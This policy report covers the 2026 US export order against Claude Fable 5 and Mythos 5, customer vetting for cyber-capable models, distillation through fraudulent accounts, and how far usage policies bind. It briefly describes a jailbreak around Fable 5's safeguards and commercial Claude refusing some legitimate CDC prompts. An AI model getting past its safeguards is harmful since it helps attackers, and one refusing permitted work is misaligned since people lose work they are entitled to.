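The rule never took effect in practice. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally did so when it came into force on November 19, 2026. By then the government had used its older powers to control two models without any rule written for them.

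### The order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Fable 5 was open to the general public and had safeguards against misuse, including hacking. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos 5, which it gave to fewer customers.

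On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any export or transfer of either model, including access for any foreign person anywhere in the world, even foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company didn't comply.

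The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone the same day, including Americans. It said it couldn't feasibly block only foreigners at such short notice. Customers could still use its other models.

#### Why the government acted

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Mayer Brown, citing public reports, adds that an American company had warned senior officials about the jailbreak, concerned that users could use the model's full ability to find unknown security flaws and write working code to exploit them.

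Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few simple, known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. The company argued that a standard this strict would stop all new releases by leading developers, since nobody yet knows how to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

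The government had better reasons than this account suggests. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous for broad release. If Fable 5 was acceptable because of its safeguards, a report that someone had bypassed them was bound to alarm officials, who might have had to act before they could establish how extensive the bypass was. Mayer Brown doubts the legal basis for the order but accepts that public information about the models' offensive abilities supports the government's concern about foreign military intelligence.

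Officials may also have worried about access from China. The Executive Brief's *White House export curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports* summarises reporting that the White House feared a group linked to China had gained access to the model. Such a group could use the model's answers to reproduce some of its abilities. The claim was unconfirmed, but if officials believed it, an order aimed at foreign access would be easier to understand. Concern about a jailbreak alone would explain such an order less well, because an American criminal could use the jailbreak too.

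*Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials who control too little may let adversaries obtain military capabilities, while controlling too much does harm that is just as serious but harder to explain. In this case the order did immediate harm by taking the models away from defenders as well as any attackers. By June 14, more than 120 security and technology professionals had signed an open letter asking for the order's removal, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

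Some observers doubted that security was the real motive. Kahn recounts that in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government's silence about its evidence made these doubts hard to dispel, but it doesn't show that the security concern was invented.

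#### How the order ended

Lutnick's second letter, sent on June 26, exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter didn't change the restrictions on Fable 5, so the public still had no access to that model.

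On June 30, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models and that it would begin restoring access the next day (announcement preserved in Willison, 2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Fortune's *Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) still called American AI policy a mess. The government had not yet replaced the letters with general rules that other developers could use to plan.

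### Is remote access an export?

The first letter had two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was the provision on military intelligence, which had never before been the basis for a licence requirement covering every foreign person.

Both grounds require something that export law can control. Mayer Brown notes that "technology" in export law means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify that item. The firm also considers it new for Commerce to treat a model itself, apart from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

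The larger dispute is whether Anthropic exports anything when a person in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question. Under Part 734, exporting includes sending an item out of the country. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the regulations call a "deemed export." This helps explain how the order could apply to Anthropic's staff. But someone who uses a model through an API receives answers, while the weights and source code stay on the server.

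BIS had long accepted this distinction. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when it sent the letter. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it went beyond the law.

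The government's case is stronger for the model's outputs. If a model writes working attack code for a user in another country, the code that crosses the border could be as harmful as a controlled file. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have been trying to address these offensive outputs, without claiming authority over AI models in general. That would be a sensible aim, but it would justify controls only on particular kinds of answer and would not explain why a Canadian needs a licence to have Fable 5 edit a letter.

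On June 18, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) called the order a significant new application of export powers, even though it concerned one developer's technology. If remote access is an export, any company that sells AI services online could need to know the nationality of everyone who uses them. Withdrawing the controls left open whether remote access is an export.

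### Could Anthropic comply?

Anthropic could stop access because it controlled the service, but it didn't know enough about its users to stop only those the order covered. An internet address may show that a user is in Texas, but not that she is French. Business accounts were harder still, because Anthropic couldn't see the individual users behind them. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that their foreign staff might be reaching the models indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents that called Anthropic's API.

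Anthropic had unusually good records at the time because it had required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks and shut down attacks. Those records could help it find someone trying to hack a bank, but prompts rarely reveal the writer's citizenship. A provider can therefore know a lot about how its model is used and still lack a fact that its legal duty depends on.

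With several months' notice, Anthropic could have introduced identity checks (discussed in the next section), but it would still have needed its business customers to check their own users. Whether that burden would be proportionate depends on how dangerous the models were, which the two sides disagreed about.

Compliance was easy to check only because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, so anyone with an account could confirm they were gone. If the company had tried to block only foreigners, BIS would have needed reliable records of each user's nationality to check whether the block worked.

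The letter of June 26 was a much better fit. For the exempted partners, Anthropic no longer had to establish each employee's nationality. It had to know which organisation was asking for access, which a provider knows from its contracts. The government could have started with a list of exempted partners, or given Anthropic a few days to propose one, unless it thought even a short delay was too dangerous.

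The order would have been far less effective if Anthropic had published the model's weights before June 12. Downloaded copies would have kept working, and the weights would probably have fallen outside the EAR, which excludes published information.

### Where export controls can still reach open weights

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place people have to pass through, where somebody can stop them.

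The clearest remaining opportunity for control is before publication, while the developer has the only copies and could still comply with a licence requirement. An article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, argues against such controls. It says they would force developers to check who their customers are, which would destroy the openness that makes open models useful, and would do little about misuse at home. This argument is persuasive for ordinary models but weaker for a model that would greatly help someone cause mass casualties, where reducing that risk could justify losing open access.

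Governments can also restrict access to computing power, because large models need expensive chips to train and run. The rule of November 2026 requires a licence for advanced computing equipment in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns and controls their customers.

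BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from evading chip restrictions by renting chips in a third country. The rule also avoids the main legal weakness of the Fable and Mythos order. BIS attached the licence requirement to the physical chips that go to the data centre, so it didn't have to treat remote access itself as an export.

A data centre is better placed to carry out this duty than Anthropic was in June. It signs contracts with a limited number of large customers, and it can ask for their ownership records before deciding whether to serve them. An inspector can read the same records. Shell companies will deceive some data centres, as they deceive sellers of lasers, but a customer that needs thousands of chips is harder to disguise than a person with a chatbot account.

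The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies in countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips. It could delay the next powerful Chinese release or make it less capable, but it would not affect models that people have already downloaded. Some American proposals, covered in a later section, would go further and penalise companies for hosting Chinese models. Neither would apply to a criminal in Ohio who runs a small open-weight model on his own computer, because he doesn't export or rent anything.

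## How far should developers vet the customers who build on their models?

When the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using two of its models, the company blocked everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. Developers can learn such facts by vetting customers. OpenAI and Anthropic now vet customers who want their models' strongest hacking abilities and ask much less of most others. That division is roughly right, although some legitimate customers have no way to get access to those abilities.

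### Identity, purpose and conduct

"Vetting" can mean confirming who a customer is, judging their stated purpose, or watching what they do after getting access.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | Cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether a real person or registered company is behind the account, and whether the developer has banned them before | What they plan to do, and whether they are acting for someone else | An identity document, often a selfie, sometimes business records |
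| Purpose | Whether the request fits the customer's known work | Lies, and plans that change later | A description of possibly confidential work, and a wait for the decision |
| Conduct | Sudden changes in use, requests that don't fit the stated purpose, accounts that act together | What happens to the outputs, and anything done through another provider | Less privacy for prompts, and the occasional wrongly blocked request |

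Suppose a man signs up with his own passport and falsely claims that a bank has hired him to test its security. He passes the identity check because the passport is real. When checking his purpose, the developer may discover the lie if it asks for the contract or phones the bank. If it accepts a well-forged contract, it can catch him only through his conduct, such as asking the model to attack a hospital.

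Identity still matters in that case, because banning him achieves little if he can return the next day under another name.

Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's checks with the "know your customer" rules for banks. Banks confirm a customer's identity, learn what the customer's normal activity looks like and look harder at riskier customers. The comparison describes the checks well but overstates their power, because a hacker whom Anthropic turns away can download a model instead, whereas a money launderer usually needs a bank at some point.

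### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to be verified before using its more advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI may now check the business, the person or both, according to its *API Organization Verification*. A business gives its legal name and address, and sometimes a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. A person shows a physical identity document from a supported country and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to run many false ones. Applicants who fail keep the access they already had.

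Both companies also run trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity. A request to find a way into a server looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or the server's owner, so the models' safeguards often block both. The programmes relax those safeguards for customers who have shown that they do defensive work.

| Tier | Who can apply | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
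| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra; the specialised GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Individuals need a paid plan |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Organisations | Stricter requirements than Defense Access |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Organisations | Anthropic reviews each one in depth with the US government |

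Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), applicants identify themselves, describe their security work and attest to their security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. It may refuse an organisation whose main business isn't defensive or whose identity it can't confirm. It also considers where the model's abilities might end up. It looks at whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police.

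OpenAI's terms for trusted access require a customer to warrant that its application, including its stated purpose, is true. The customer must also tell OpenAI if anything material changes and immediately report suspected misuse of its access. If a customer lies, OpenAI can cut off access for breach of contract without having to prove an attack. OpenAI says it doesn't expect these requirements to prevent all misuse.

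Vetting continues after approval. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access later. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak doesn't automatically include zero data retention.

Biology programmes could use the same design, and a customer's purpose may be easier to check there. A laboratory that works with dangerous pathogens usually has permits and a biosafety committee, so a developer can ask for documents that a freelance security researcher wouldn't have.

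Some limits depend on a customer's location or owner, regardless of how the customer plans to use the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The ownership limit is harder to enforce because a company registered in Singapore, for example, can prove its name and address without revealing who ultimately controls it.

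A duty to vet applicants for such programmes meets the test for a coherent duty. The developer knows to act when it receives an application, and it can refuse access to its own servers. A regulator can check compliance by reading the files on past decisions, or by submitting a few fictitious applications to see which succeed.

### The customer's own customers

Approving one customer could give many others access to a model. If a security firm with 500 clients gets access to a model with relaxed safeguards and builds it into a product, all 500 may be able to use the model even though nobody has vetted them.

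OpenAI deals with this mainly by prohibition. Customers may use Daybreak only internally, and may not resell it or put it in anything their own customers use. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, a separate partner programme lets approved security companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their products.

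Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a customer wants to offer. It accepts applications for managed services, in which only a security firm's staff prompt the model and see its raw output, and the firm's client receives a finished result, such as a report or repaired code. A company officer has to sign off on the arrangement. Anthropic isn't yet taking applications for products that clients operate themselves.

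The managed-service rule is sensible because Anthropic doesn't have to know each client, only that the firm's staff stand between the client and the model, which an auditor can check by looking at how the service works. The firm still has to confirm that a client owns the system it wants tested, since Anthropic can't easily do that from outside.

Once clients can use such products directly, the firm that sells the product should have to vet those clients to the same standard it met itself, because it has the contracts and can refuse a sale. This vetting would be excessive for an ordinary product, such as a chatbot that answers questions about train times. The deployer of an ordinary product should tell users what they may not do and close the accounts of those who do it, without checking users' identities.

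### Sales through a cloud platform

When a business buys a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company runs the account, but the developer can still vet the customer itself. For Anthropic's cyber programme, the customer opens an account in Anthropic's verification portal, links it to its cloud account and applies there, and Anthropic decides whether to approve the application. Customers who use OpenAI's trusted-access models through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, likewise need OpenAI's approval.

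This prevents an applicant whom Anthropic has refused from trying again with three cloud companies that don't know about the refusal. But a developer can confirm a customer's identity much more easily than it can monitor what the customer does on another company's service. On Google Cloud, the customer has to switch on data sharing with Anthropic. On Bedrock, Anthropic's staff can't yet review prompts that automated filters have flagged, although the programme normally requires this review. Anthropic therefore offers the programme there only to organisations that already have an exemption from its data-retention rules.

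Those organisations can use the models with zero data retention. Anthropic presumably trusts them, but this arrangement makes it rely more on having judged them correctly at the start. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes an earlier version of the programme, which was not available on Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

The developer should decide who gets the dangerous capabilities, and the cloud company should supply the information that only it can see, such as payment details, linked accounts and flagged prompts. A law that put the whole duty to vet customers on one of them would leave gaps. For an open-weight model, the hosting company has to do any vetting alone.

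### Fraudulent accounts and resold access

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, seeking answers to train their own models on. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

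The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Checks at sign-up had failed to keep these customers out. Anthropic identified the campaigns by monitoring conduct for patterns across many accounts, and in some cases other companies that had seen the same behaviour provided confirmation.

Much of this access came through resellers, who buy access to a model and sell it on without permission. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers. The accounts were spread across Anthropic's own service and cloud platforms, so neither Anthropic nor any cloud company could see the whole network on its own. Anthropic has since strengthened verification for some types of account and begun sharing technical warning signs with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities.

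The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also sees criminals using resold access. On November 24, it warned that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

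Better vetting by API providers would hinder the resellers but would do nothing about the open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, says that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. A drop in detected misuse after a developer tightens its checks could therefore mean that the attackers have moved elsewhere.

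A reasonable duty would be for providers to look for accounts that act together, close them and warn other providers. An inspector could check a provider's records of all three. No provider could comply with a duty to prevent all resale, since it can't see who is using its model through a customer that passes every check.

### Why checking everyone flags mostly innocent people

When very few customers are malicious, most of those flagged by even a good check will be innocent. Suppose an API provider has a million customers, of whom one in 10,000 is malicious, and its check flags 90% of malicious customers and 1% of innocent ones. These rates are invented, and a real check would probably be less accurate.

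There are 100 malicious customers, and the check flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent customers, or 9,999 people. In general, if *p* is the share of customers who are malicious, *d* the share of those that the check detects and *f* the share of innocent customers it wrongly flags, the proportion of flags that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here only 0.9% of the customers the provider flagged would be malicious, so it would flag about 111 innocent customers for every malicious one. To get even half of its flags right, it would have to cut false alarms from one innocent customer in 100 to about one in 11,000.

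Now suppose that the provider puts its most dangerous capabilities in a restricted tier and checks only those who apply for it. The 10,000 applicants include half of the malicious customers, because those customers want the restricted capabilities.

| | Checking every customer | Checking applicants for the restricted tier |
|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious customers among them | 100 | 50 |
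| Malicious customers flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 9,999 | About 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 31% |
| Malicious customers who pass | 10 | 5 |

If each flag takes two hours of staff time to investigate, checking everyone takes about 20,000 hours, compared with fewer than 300 for checking only the applicants. With so few cases, the provider has time to phone an applicant's employer or ask for a contract before refusing anyone.

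Accuracy improves only if malicious customers are more common among the applicants than in the customer base as a whole. If the rate were the same, with one malicious customer among the 10,000, the share of correct flags would still be about 0.9%. Even then, the tier would spare nearly 9,900 innocent people from suspicion.

Tiered vetting also can't fix a check that professionals know how to beat. If the check detected only 30% of 50 malicious applicants, 35 would get in. The provider therefore has to keep monitoring customers after approving them.

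The other 50 malicious customers never apply and keep ordinary access. Tiered access is therefore safe only if the safeguards on ordinary access work. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 began with a report that someone had got around those safeguards. The provider should monitor everyone's use with automated filters, even if it asks only a few customers for documents.

OpenAI's programme follows this logic. In *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem*, the company promises "safeguards that rise with capability", and its *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports 2,000 approved organisations. A company of OpenAI's size can review that many by hand.

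The restricted tier should cover only capabilities that attackers can't easily get elsewhere. Attackers can already download GLM-5.3, for example. Once a capability is that easy to get, vetting mostly inconveniences honest customers, and a developer should remove the capability from the tier. Developers would therefore have to review what the tier covers every few months.

### Gated downloads

A developer that releases open weights can copy the first step of this process by making people fill in a form before they download a model. The *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes this for Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models that Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in October 2026. Anyone who downloads the models from Hugging Face must first accept an acceptable-use policy. The form records that acceptance and gives the developers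 a way to send updates to deployers.

Developers can also use a gate to collect a name, an employer and a purpose, but the answers are weak evidence unless somebody checks them. The gate screens only the first recipient. The Apache 2.0 licence on Apertus lets people copy the models, change them and pass them on. If a student downloads Apertus, compresses it to run on a laptop and posts the result, thousands of people can take that version without seeing the form, and the developers would have a record of only the student's acceptance.

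Xu, Turki and colleagues regard their models' limited abilities as the main defence against malicious misuse, and don't rely on the gate to keep malicious users out. They assume that anyone can train away a model's refusals, so before release they tested versions with the refusals already removed.

The gate is more useful for reaching honest users. If the developers find that Apertus gives dangerous medical advice, they can warn the hospitals that downloaded it through the gate. This gives them something like a device maker's customer list, though much less complete. It would make sense to require releasers to keep such a list for models that people are likely to use in medicine or other sensitive work, but not to vet everyone who ends up with a copy, because the releaser has no contact with most of them. Strict vetting is possible only while the releaser shares the weights with a few partners,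 as in the staged releases discussed in a later section.

### Privacy, exclusion and small firms

Many people don't want to show a passport to use a chatbot. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users fear Anthropic will store their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic says in *Identity verification on Claude* that it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and never to train models. An outside company, Persona, holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for example to decide an appeal, but doesn't keep copies.

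These limits are worthwhile, but someone could still steal the documents from Persona. The best protection is to ask fewer people for them. Anthropic doesn't fully do this, since it may also ask for identification during routine checks on its platform. Someone with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as a dissident using Claude for translation, should be able to use an ordinary model without proving who they are.

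Vetting also excludes people who have done nothing wrong. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a solo developer describes trying to verify with a Taiwanese identity card. The card was in Chinese and the account was in English, so the system reported a mismatch and locked. The developer then corrected the account to match a passport but couldn't try again, and got what seemed to be automated replies from support. This is one person's report, but it fits OpenAI's published rules, under which nobody can manually override a verification result and the company won't give details of a decision.

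OpenAI has also admitted a larger error. After a technical problem in its verification process, it removed Daybreak Blue access from the individuals affected, apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee that they would get it back. Daybreak also isn't available in every region, so a hospital's security team in an excluded country can't use it for defence, even though attackers may be using AI against the hospital.

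A duty to vet should come with a duty to give refused applicants a general reason, such as "we couldn't confirm your employer", and to have a human reconsider the decision on request. Companies can object that a refused applicant loses only the extra capabilities, and that detailed reasons would teach fraudsters how to pass next time. This justifies keeping the details of fraud checks secret, but not having no person who can correct an obvious mistake. Anthropic already publishes its general grounds for refusal and invites people to contact it if their identity check keeps failing.

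Vetting is harder on small firms than on large ones. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to have a paid plan and a physical security key, which is a modest expense for a professional, but being shut out of a market is more serious. A start-up that wants to sell an automated security scanner built on Claude's restricted capabilities can't yet apply for access, while Cloudflare and Cisco already have a route into OpenAI's partner programme. If developers choose partners by reputation, established security companies will get the best models first and new competitors may never catch up.

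Developers can fairly answer that their ordinary models remain open to everyone. A small firm can use Claude without approval to review its code, find flaws and fix known problems. Developers also have more reason to trust a company that has protected customers for years than one founded last month. But a firm's age and size are crude substitutes for knowing who runs it, whose systems it will test and how well it protects its access. Developers should publish criteria based on those facts, apply them equally to a three-person company and to Cisco, and set a deadline for decisions.

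## What does a usage policy achieve where nobody can watch the use?

An API provider can stop serving a customer who breaks its usage policy. A developer that publishes its weights usually learns of a breach only if someone reports it, and the policy may never have bound the person responsible.

### Contract, licence or request

Whether a policy binds anyone depends on its legal form.

| Form | Whom it binds | What the developer can do about a breach |
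|---|---|---|
| Terms of an API contract | The customer who accepted them | Restrict or close the account; claim damages |
| Conditions in a licence for weights | Anyone who needs the licence in order to copy the model, or who agreed to its terms | Sue, if it can find the person |
| A request in the model's documentation | Probably nobody | Ask the person to stop |

API customers accept the provider's terms when they open an account, and those terms normally include the usage policy. The provider rarely needs to go to court to enforce it.

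A developer could rely on copyright or contract to enforce a usage policy on downloaded weights. If copyright protects the weights, copying them requires the developer's permission, which can come with conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the author of free software could sue for infringement when someone ignored the conditions of its licence. The user doesn't have to sign anything. But copyright requires a human author, and nobody wrote the billions of numbers in a weights file. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) considers weights less likely than source code to qualify for copyright, though there is no settled precedent.

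Contract law can bind a user even if copyright doesn't cover the weights, but only if the user agreed to the terms. A gated download records only the first recipient's agreement. Chae and colleagues note that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

### What developers attach to their weights

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Almost all had a model card, which describes a model and how to use it, and 85% stated a licence. Only 106 models, or 21.2%, had a usage policy. More popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. The contents of a model card depended mostly on which company had written it.

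The 21.2% leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up another 19.2% of the sample. Including them would raise the figure to about 40%. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but publishes it on a separate website and doesn't mention it in the model cards or licences. Chae and colleagues were right to exclude Qwen if the question is whether users are told about the rules, since a person could download a Qwen model, read everything that came with it and never learn that the policy exists.

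Of the models, 61.4% had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. Chae and colleagues argue that these licences leave almost no room for limits on use. Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad rights to use, change and share the work. It lists all the conditions for sharing the work, and none of them concerns how people use it. It also doesn't require anyone to accept it, so it can't supply the agreement that a separate policy would need. If a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and posts a web page forbidding its use for surveillance, the licence still allows that use and will often override the page.

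The Software Freedom Conservancy, which defended California's draft law on licence revocation, takes a different view of permissive licences. In an essay on the Conservancy's website, *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) points out that licences such as MIT let people who redistribute software add their own terms. A company could therefore release a model under the MIT licence with an extra clause.

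Both arguments can be right. A developer may write any licence it likes, including MIT plus a list of forbidden uses. But if it labels the model "MIT" and puts the list somewhere else, users can reasonably rely on the label. A developer that wants its limits to bind people should put them in the licence, as Meta does with its Llama models and the BigScience project does with the "responsible AI licence" for its BLOOM model. Of the sample, 17.8% had a custom licence of this kind. Another 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which had a separate policy that the model card mentions.

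Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for models, with the usage policy attached as an exhibit. The result would no longer be open source in the usual sense, because the Open Source Initiative's standard definition doesn't allow licences to restrict what a work is used for. Custom terms also accumulate as people build on each other's work. Some of DeepSeek's smaller models, for example, were made from another company's model and come under both that model's licence and the MIT licence. A small firm that combines several models may need a lawyer to work out what it has agreed to.

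### Licences that get lost on the way

Even a well-written licence can't inform people who never receive it. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked how often licence texts accompany models. They traced 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to a GitHub application that loads the model. To exclude abandoned and toy projects, they generally kept only models with at least one like and applications with at least one star.

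They then took the 28,724 chains in which every link was labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. All three licences require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. Software searched each project's files for both and counted a licence as present if at least 90% of its text was there.

| | Models on Hugging Face | Applications on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Projects checked | 4,077 | 16,408 |
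| Had both the licence text and a copyright notice | 3.2% | 74.2% |

The licence text was missing from 95.8% of the models, which had only a label such as "apache-2.0". When a model included both the text and the notice, only 5.75% of the applications built on it kept the notice.

Jewitt and colleagues worry mainly about honest users. Without the licence text, someone who relies on the label may be outside the licence and could face a copyright claim. A court might well accept the label as sufficient permission, but a company's lawyers would prefer to avoid the risk.

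The findings are also bad news for developers who want to limit use, because people who drop a short, familiar licence text that imposes almost no obligations may also drop a four-page list of forbidden uses. This is only indirect evidence, since the audit didn't cover custom licences like Llama's, which people may handle more carefully. The gap between the two websites suggests that the problem is largely habit. Programmers on GitHub usually include a licence file, and a hub could encourage the same habit by requiring the full text before it displays a licence label.

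### Enforcing a policy with and without an account

API providers can enforce a policy against individual accounts and publish what they find so that others know what to look for. Anthropic did both with the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts it linked to three Chinese companies. It needed evidence that the accounts had broken its terms, but it didn't need to find the people behind them or prove its case in court.

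A developer that releases weights has to take many more steps to enforce its licence. Suppose a man downloads an image model whose licence forbids sexual images of real people, and uses it to make fake nude pictures of a colleague. The developer would have to find out about the pictures, establish that its model made them, identify the man, show that the licence binds him and ask a court for an order. If he lives abroad, it may need a foreign court. It would also struggle to show what it had lost, since it gave the model away. The decisions that Chae and colleagues cite on these points concern ordinary software and websites, so the developer would be asking the court to extend them to model weights.

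The colleague has better options than the licence. In many places, making or sharing such pictures is illegal whatever the licence says, and the police can investigate without involving the developer. The same is true of fraud and most hacking. For conduct that is already a crime, a usage policy adds little beyond a reason to close the user's account, and a releaser has no account to close.

A usage policy matters more when the law allows something the developer wants to prevent. The most important dispute over such a policy was about a model the developer had never released openly.

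### Anthropic and the Defense Department

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used models called Claude Gov through Anthropic's partner companies. The usage policy for these models allowed uses that the commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

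Anthropic had no way to check whether the Department obeyed the policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats this as undisputed and describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic can't enforce technologically. It also finds that the company can't directly see how the Department uses the model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect some harmful activity in real time and can intervene, while Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the software that produces them can't affect what the model does. In a filing in a parallel case, covered in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said it also had no "kill switch."

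In autumn 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, saying Claude wasn't safe enough for either use. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, which shut it out of defence contracts. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

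Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, the court in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November.

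The majority's worry applies more to limits trained into a model than to a usage policy. A model that has learned to refuse certain requests may refuse at a bad moment, whether or not its developer is watching, while a contract clause can't make a model stop working. Something like this happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, where commercial Claude refused some prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Trained refusals are one of the few limits that stay with a model wherever it runs, though anyone who holds the weights can train them away.

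Both sides probably fought so hard over a promise that Anthropic couldn't check because it would still have had some effect. The Department has lawyers who read contracts and employees who might report a breach to Congress or the press. If a breach came to light, Anthropic could claim that the Department had broken its word and refuse to supply newer models. Hegseth seems to have thought the promise mattered, since he told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the Department. An anonymous person who downloads a model has much less to fear from breaking a promise.

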